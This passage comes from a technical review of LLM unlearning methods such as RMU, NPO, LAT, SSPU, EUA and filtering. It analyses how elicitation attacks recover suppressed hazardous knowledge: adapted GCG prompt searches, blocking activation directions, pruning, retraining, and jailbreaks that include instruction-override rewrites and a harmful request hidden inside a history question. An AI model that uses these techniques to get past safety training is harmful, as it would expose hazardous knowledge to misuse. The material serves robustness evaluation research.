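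∇J(c·u + ε) ≈ 0

and the gradient gets closer to zero as ε shrinks. In the toy example, a better word might move the second number from 0.2 to 0.21, which makes almost no difference to the output. The search has practically nothing to go on.

The same assumption also explains the gibberish. Under it, the model's scores for possible next tokens follow, to a first approximation, a normal distribution around values that are the same for every hazardous prompt, so the output barely depends on the question. Dang and colleagues checked part of this on 3,260 WMDP questions and found that the top token's score was generally lower in the RMU model than in the original, and varied less.

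They also found that RMU works well at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr and poorly from layer 11 onwards. In the later layers, the activations on hazardous text were already larger than c, and training failed to change them. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed c with a value scaled to each text's own activations. It reduced the biology score to 23.7 per cent, compared with 28.8 for their own run of RMU, but lowered the MMLU score by a further two points.

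The account of the failed search is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The original GCG result is cited as implicit confirmation, but that is the result the account is meant to explain. A small gradient also isn't enough to defeat GCG, because the search uses gradients to rank possible token replacements, and shrinking them all by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. For the explanation to work, the remaining gradient has to be unreliable as well as small.

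A more serious problem is that they conclude RMU erases knowledge as well as stopping it from coming back under attack, but their explanation doesn't require any erasure. A model that had kept every fact would deprive GCG of a useful gradient in the same way, provided its activations on hazardous prompts were all close to c·u. Security researchers call this gradient masking, and they usually take it as a reason to change the attack.

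### Taking the noise out

In July 2024, two researchers spent a few days comparing the activations of the public RMU model with those of the original Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, the activations were similar in the early layers but suddenly diverged after layer 7, with RMU's becoming much larger. The researchers averaged the difference over a set of prompts to get one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then blocked both directions throughout the model. This recovered about 71 per cent of the accuracy lost to RMU on biology and 45 per cent on cybersecurity.

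They concluded that RMU works at two depths. Most of its effect on biology was shallow, because it disappeared when they removed the noise. They thought the rest might be real unlearning and offered a possible mechanism. RMU's training changes what feed-forward neurons write into the residual stream, but not what makes them fire. A neuron that used to help with questions about viruses might now write noise instead, so removing the noise would not restore its old contribution. Their early experiments on this mechanism were inconclusive.

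The RMU developer who questioned whether the method should count as unlearning at all added in the same reply that another group had since extended it to other kinds of harm. That group called it "circuit breaking", which the developer thought might be a better description of RMU.

Later in 2024, Łucki and colleagues used a more thorough attack to recover most of the knowledge that had seemed deeply unlearned. They estimated a separate direction for each layer instead of one for the whole model. Blocking these directions raised the RMU model's biology score to 64.7 per cent, slightly above the original model's 64.4. Its cybersecurity score rose from 27.7 to 41.6 per cent, compared with 42.6 for the original. The attack therefore recovered 93 per cent of the lost cybersecurity score, up from 45 per cent in the earlier analysis.

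Blocking the direction at layer 7 alone gave 56.7 per cent on biology, a recovered share of 78 per cent. This is evidence against ε being negligible. Training pushed layer 7 hardest towards c·u, and everything the later layers receive must pass through it, so what remained after removing the push must still have contained enough information about the question for those layers to answer it.

### RMU, NPO and ordinary safety training

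Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on three protected versions of Zephyr. The first was the public RMU model. They trained the second with NPO, adding a penalty for forgetting the retain set. They trained the third, a baseline for ordinary safety training, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. For hazardous questions, the preferred reply was a stock refusal and the other was the correct answer. Every row of the table except the last gives accuracy on WMDP biology.

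| Test | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adapted prompt search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Blocking a direction at every layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Retraining on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Retraining on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
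| MMLU before any attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

On plain questions, a model trained only to prefer refusals scored as low as the two unlearned models. The standard WMDP score therefore doesn't distinguish unlearning from safety training, even though it ignores refusals and takes the most probable of the four answer letters.

RMU usually resisted attacks less well than the safety training it was meant to improve on. The only exception in the table is the logit lens, which reads the activations without changing them. RMU had also passed its developers' probe test, which also only reads activations. Noise that hides the answer from such tools would explain both results.

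The attacks are unlikely to have supplied the answers. The researchers pruned weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions. Removing these weights, 0.9 per cent of the RMU model's total, raised its biology score by 24 points. Pruning only deletes weights and can't add new facts to a model, so those weights must have been suppressing facts that were already there.

The paper's abstract calls the ten retain-set examples unrelated, but they come from papers on general biology, which is somewhat related to the test's subject. Still, ten passages of safe biology can't teach a model the answers to some 400 more questions, the equivalent of the rise of almost 32 points on this test. General ability also hardly changed, as MMLU scores dropped by less than two points.

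The researchers' adapted prompt search, which they call enhanced GCG, addresses weaknesses in the original. Once a hazardous term triggers RMU's noise, the noise continues for the rest of the prompt, so enhanced GCG looks for text to put before the question that prevents the noise from starting. It also judges each candidate partly by whether the activations in early layers move closer to the original model's, which gives the search a signal that doesn't depend on the output. Łucki and colleagues warn that testing with standard GCG can make noise-based methods look more robust than they are.

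The trigger for the noise seems fairly superficial. Inserting stray characters at regular intervals in the questions did not significantly change the RMU model's score, but altering only the words that triggered the noise greatly improved its accuracy.

### Does NPO remove more?

Łucki and colleagues write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" because it was consistently more robust than RMU or DPO. They suggest that gradient ascent, on which NPO builds, may be a promising way to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights, perhaps combined with methods that work on activations. Their table mostly supports the claim about robustness, since every attack that changes the prompt, the activations or the weights recovered less hazardous knowledge from the NPO model than from the other two.

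"Consistently" is a little too strong. The logit lens recovered more knowledge from the NPO model than from the RMU model. The NPO model had also lost six points on MMLU before any attack, compared with one for RMU. Blocking directions lowered its MMLU score further, from 52.1 to 45.6, so the attack damaged the model as well as recovering knowledge, and the biology score of 45.1 per cent may understate what was left.

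The strongest evidence against deep removal is that retraining on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the biology scores of all three models. Full recovery without any hazardous text is hard to explain if NPO had removed the knowledge, although a thousand general biology questions could have taught the models something and also gave them practice at answering instead of refusing. NPO seems instead to make the knowledge harder to reach, while doing more damage to the models' other abilities.

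The comparison also depends on how the two models were tuned. RMU's developers had tuned and released the RMU model, while the NPO model came from a limited search over settings by people mainly interested in the attacks. Better settings might make NPO less damaging or less resistant.

### Why later tests found RMU robust

Two later studies rank RMU among the most resistant methods. Jang and colleagues found that rewording and translation barely changed RMU's score, and they found nothing useful when they probed its activations, even with the Hindi filler that had exposed retained knowledge in ELM. In the WMDP++ tests, Diamant and colleagues found that RMU had the lowest worst-case biology score of five methods on both Llama and Zephyr.

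The first of these results fits the earlier attacks quite well. Jang and colleagues gave their attacker only text and output probabilities, and they hadn't designed any of their prompts to stop the noise. Their probes, like those of RMU's developers, read the activations with the noise still in them. Che and colleagues saw the same split on Llama 3, where tampering recovered far more knowledge from the RMU model than any of their prompts did.

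The result in WMDP++ is harder to reconcile. Diamant and colleagues downloaded the same public RMU version of Zephyr and used the official enhanced GCG code, but recovered far less knowledge.

| WMDP biology | Łucki and colleagues | Diamant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr (%) | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| RMU, plain questions (%) | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| RMU, enhanced GCG (%) | 53.9 | 36.4 |
| RMU, recovered share (%) | 70 | 14 |
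| NPO, plain questions (%) | 29.5 | 25.3 |
| NPO, enhanced GCG (%) | 46.0 | 51.7 |
| NPO, recovered share (%) | 47 | 65 |

RMU is weaker than NPO in one column and much stronger in the other. The change in NPO's figures could be due to the model, because Diamant and colleagues used another group's public NPO model instead of the one Łucki and colleagues had trained. That can't explain the change in RMU's figures, because both teams used the same RMU weights. Small differences in how the teams asked the questions can't explain it either, since the scores before the attack are within two points of each other.

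Damage to the model probably accounts for some of RMU's good results on Llama, but it can't explain why one attack on Zephyr worked and the other failed. Both teams attacked the same damaged RMU version of Zephyr, which also did badly on safe questions close to the hazardous ones.

The remaining possible explanation is the attack itself, which differed between the papers in ways that could matter a lot. Łucki and colleagues adapted theirs to RMU, for example by giving more weight to the early part of the text, where the noise starts. Diamant and colleagues list one set of attack settings for all five methods and don't mention those changes. Their settings also include a reward for fluent text, which Łucki's team had dropped. Their attack worked in general, since it achieved 65 per cent recovery from NPO, but it may have been badly suited to RMU.

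Differences in search effort could also explain the gap. Diamant and colleagues don't report how many steps their search took or how many times they ran it. Łucki and colleagues refer to their "best performing prefixes", so they evidently had several to choose from. Neither paper shows how much the result varies between runs. If most searches end near 36 per cent and an occasional one reaches 54, the two papers would hardly disagree.

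The format of the prompt may matter most. Chat software wraps each message in a template, which is a set of markers that show who is speaking. Łucki and colleagues found attack texts that worked only with the template or only without it. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 51.4 per cent with the template, the same score they report for enhanced GCG on RMU in chat format, and 31.2 per cent without it. This 20-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between the two papers' results. Diamant and colleagues say they used the template for one of their other attacks, but they don't say whether they used it for this one. Running one of the original attack texts through the WMDP++ scoring, with and without the template, would probably settle much of the question.

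It is also unclear whether the noise explains RMU's failures on safe questions, though it seems likely. A trigger that reacts to particular terms would also react to them in harmless questions, and the fall in virology scores fits that. If the noise is the cause, blocking the direction should restore the safe answers along with the hazardous ones. Nobody has tested this, because Diamant and colleagues didn't run that attack and Łucki and colleagues didn't have the safe questions.

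None of this shows that RMU removes knowledge. A weak result from one search doesn't refute a strong result from another, and the evidence from pruning, retraining and blocking directions doesn't depend on the search. WMDP++ includes none of those attacks. Removing a similar direction from an RMU version of Llama-3-8B also recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, so the weakness isn't limited to Zephyr.

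The disagreement matters more to a company that keeps its weights private, because its customers could still use an attack text that someone else found. One team found that such a text recovers most of the lost accuracy, while the other found that it recovers very little. Until someone explains the difference, a cautious company should plan for the higher recovery figure.

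## Methods trained to resist elicitation, and their costs

Most of the attacks that exposed RMU's weaknesses came after its release. Developers of some other methods prepare for attacks by disturbing the model during unlearning, limiting which changes the training can make, or keeping the unwanted material out of the training data. They usually report good resistance, but usually to attacks they chose themselves.

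### Training under disturbance

A developer could search for prompts that bring the knowledge back and train the model against each one, but the searches take a lot of compute. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches when training a model to refuse harmful requests, and found that the prompt search needed about 700 times as many runs of the model as LAT.

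LAT treats the model as two parts. The first, f, turns a text x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into an answer. An attacker adds a disturbance δ, up to a set size, that minimises

L(g(f(x) + δ), unwanted answer)

where L measures how far the output is from the stated answer. With the disturbance in place, training changes the weights to minimise

L(g(f(x) + δ), wanted answer)

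and the two steps repeat. For the Orrin Bay ferry, the attacker looks for a small change to the activations that makes the model say "Marigold", and training teaches the model to resist it. If many different prompts affect the activations in similar ways, the model should also resist prompts that nobody has tried.

Sheshadri and colleagues first added LAT to a variant of the "Who's Harry Potter" method. They tested the model in Spanish, with jailbreak prompts, and with a summary or excerpt of the books in the prompt. When the prompt included the summary, the average Familiarity score was 0.12 without LAT and 0.04 with it, compared with 0.58 for the original model.

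They also added LAT to gradient ascent and RMU on Zephyr, then retrained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two forget-set passages. On average, retraining closed 75 per cent of the gap to the original model for the models trained without LAT and 60 per cent for those trained with it.

Part of that improvement comes from the LAT version's lower starting score. On cybersecurity questions, the plain RMU model's score rose from 28.4 to 35.0 per cent and the LAT version's from 24.4 to 31.0, so both gained 6.6 points. The LAT version's recovered share is smaller only because it started lower. On biology, the retrained models scored 50.3 per cent without LAT and 43.0 with it, but that 7.3-point difference is based on three runs of each and has a standard error of about 9 points.

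Later tests found less benefit from LAT. In Che and colleagues' study, attacks raised RMU's biology score by about as much with LAT as without it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking with LAT performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to resist some input attacks better.

### Restricting where the update acts

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to try to make unlearning more precise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set. Many of these vectors correspond to recognisable topics. The researchers found the vectors most and least active on cybersecurity text. Each of these two groups defines a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of its vectors.

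Their method, SSPU, minimises

‖h_forget − c‖² + α‖h_retain − h_old‖² + λ Σ ‖(I − UUᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

The first two terms resemble RMU's, except that the target c is a random vector from the unrelated subspace. The last term penalises any part of the weight change from p₀ (before training) to p (after training) that falls outside the cybersecurity subspace, which U describes.

On a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, SSPU lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 37.6 to 23.9 per cent, while RMU lowered it to 27.1. SSPU also lowered accuracy on school mathematics less, from 43.8 to 42.1 per cent, compared with 39.8 for RMU.

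To test resistance, the researchers rewrote the questions as hypothetical scenarios, role-play, commands to ignore earlier instructions, and stories. SSPU scored 25 per cent or less in every format, about three points below RMU. But the original model was only 13 points above chance on the plain questions, and both unlearned models were already close to chance, so the test had little room to show a difference between them. The researchers also didn't test retraining or changes to the activations, which had worked best against RMU. Those attacks are the most important ones to test on SSPU, because it keeps RMU's basic idea of pushing activations towards an arbitrary vector.

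### Deleting the answer and refusing the question

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, combine unlearning with a refusal. Their method, EUA, uses a quantity called energy:

E = −log Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_v is the model's score for token v. Energy is low when some tokens have high scores, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model has an answer. Training raises the energy on forgotten material and keeps it low on retained material. When someone uses the model, software calculates each reply's energy and substitutes a refusal if the energy is too high.

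High energy alone doesn't show that a model has forgotten anything, because energy can rise without changing the probability of any answer. Suppose a model's scores for the *Marigold*, the *Dolphin* and the *Heron* are 2, 1 and 0. The energy is −2.4, and the *Marigold* has a probability of 67 per cent. Subtracting 2 from every score raises the energy to −0.4 but leaves all three probabilities unchanged. On TOFU, the probabilities of the forgotten answers fell to almost zero, so EUA did more than shift every score by the same amount.

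The researchers credit the refusal check for EUA's resistance to prompts. Like ECO's classifier, though, the check protects only a hosted service.

### Blending unlearned models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, mainly try to reduce the cost of tuning. They blend the weights of several unlearned models, sometimes with the original, and look for the blend that minimises

√(F² + (1 − R)²)

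where F and R are the extraction strengths on forgotten and retained material. This made the search for good settings 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient.

The researchers claim only that the blended models are about as robust as unblended ones. For a weighted form of gradient ascent on TOFU, blending raised the forgetting score from 8.7 to 9.0 out of 10. After one pass of retraining on the forget set, the blended and unblended models all scored between 7.0 and 7.1. The search selects models partly by extraction strength, which is also part of the forgetting score used to evaluate them. The researchers admit that their argument against leaks is "only as strong as the evaluation metric".

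### How the 2026 papers test themselves

*Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* share a first author and use the same three attacks: a French translation, two fixed jailbreak prompts, and one pass of retraining on the forget set. EUA's forgetting score on TOFU fell only from 9.5 to 9.4 out of 10 under the translation and jailbreak attacks.

The two jailbreak prompts are poorly suited to finding retained knowledge. Both are meant to make a chatbot drop its usual character rather than recall facts about invented authors. One includes an instruction to make up an answer if the model doesn't have one, and the other ends with a request for only an acknowledgement and a self-introduction. A model could follow either prompt without revealing any knowledge it retained. French is also a fairly easy test, since unlearning in English tends to carry over better to related languages in the same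 script.

Retraining was the hardest of the three attacks to resist. After one pass through the Harry Potter forget set, EUA scored 13 for verbatim recall, compared with 28 for the next best method and almost 100 for the original model. This suggests that EUA slows relearning. But the retraining text was the forgotten text itself, and neither paper compares the result with a model that had never seen the books.

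Yang, Yu and colleagues compared EUA with other refusal methods unevenly. They designed attacks for individual methods among the others. One attack added a line cancelling an earlier instruction to refuse, which cut one method's detection of forbidden questions from 71 to 49 per cent. EUA detected 100 per cent before and after attack, but they describe no attack designed to defeat its energy check.

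Both papers also use a language model to judge the quality of replies, with a rubric that favours refusals. A relevant reply that doesn't refuse gets at most 3 out of 10 for relevance, although a model with no training data about an author might well guess rather than refuse. The judge doesn't seem to have followed the rubric closely. The rubric caps correct answers at 2.6 overall, yet an original model that had memorised the answers scored 6.3.

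### Why the attacks should be new to the developer

Suppose a developer trains or tunes a model against a set T of known attacks but claims that it resists a larger class, A. Worst-case recall is then

W(M, A) = max[W(M, T), W(M, A∖T)]

where A∖T contains the attacks that the developer didn't use. Training lowers the first figure and may leave the second unchanged. Only new attacks can reveal the difference, as when Patil and colleagues' paraphrase defence failed against rewordings that it hadn't trained on.

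Choosing between finished models creates the same problem. A developer who builds 20 versions and publishes the one that does best in French can no longer use French as an independent test, even if the training included no French.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to resist jailbreaks, and none of their six standard attacks succeeded more than 7 per cent of the time. When they experimented by hand, they still got past its defences by putting the harmful request inside an innocent question about school history, a method their fixed list of attacks had missed.

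### Never learning the material

Filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by removing the relevant documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list key terms from WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter discarded every flagged document. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as safe. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

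The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the unlearned ones. But the attack used only 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used to train each model. Filtering increases the text and computing needed to add the knowledge, but it can't stop someone who has enough of both.

Filtered models can still use documents in the prompt. Circuit breaking helps prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

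Developers can't filter the training data of a model they have already trained. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers a compromise called UNDO. The developer first suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then adds noise to the weights of a copy and trains it to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. The noise should disrupt knowledge hidden in the weights, while the training restores the abilities still visible in those outputs. But if the outputs reveal traces of the suppressed knowledge, the copy may learn them.

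UNDO resisted relearning better than the rival methods at every attack strength the researchers tried. It takes considerably more compute than ordinary unlearning, but the extra compute is small if the developer already plans to distil the model (train a new model on its outputs), for example to make a cheaper version.

### Does resistance require damage?

Models trained with methods such as TAR and RepNoise seemed to resist elicitation because the training had damaged them. Most methods that alter a trained model also reduce its general ability somewhat, as measured by MMLU.

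| Method | Knowledge targeted | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter unlearning with LAT | Harry Potter | 46.7 | 43.9 |
| SSPU | Cybersecurity | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| EUA | Biology and cybersecurity | 58.5 | 52.6 |
| Best blended model in *UnlearningSoup* | Biology and cybersecurity | 58.5 | 54.1 |

LAT accounts for 1.7 of the 2.8 points lost in the first row, since the same unlearning method without it scored 45.6 per cent.

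However, more resistance doesn't always mean more damage. On the Harry Potter benchmark, the model trained with EUA relearned the least and did best on the material it was supposed to keep, scoring 50 versus 29 to 46 for the other methods. The original model scored 67, so EUA still did substantial damage. Adding LAT to gradient ascent also improved forgetting and general ability, probably because gradient ascent alone does so much damage.

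O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can lack knowledge of a subject without losing other abilities. Their filtered models resisted retraining and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. This suggests that much of the damage from unlearning comes from changing weights that also support other knowledge, which filtering avoids.

The evidence doesn't show that filtering leaves all useful knowledge intact, because "unrelated" leaves out harmless biology. In the last stage of training, the stricter filter discarded 9.4 per cent of documents and the weaker one 5.0 per cent. The classifier had therefore judged nearly half of the flagged documents safe, but the stricter filter discarded them anyway. A general exam might barely show that loss. A fairer comparison would test filtered and unlearned versions of the same model on safe questions about neighbouring topics, like the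 boundary questions in WMDP++.
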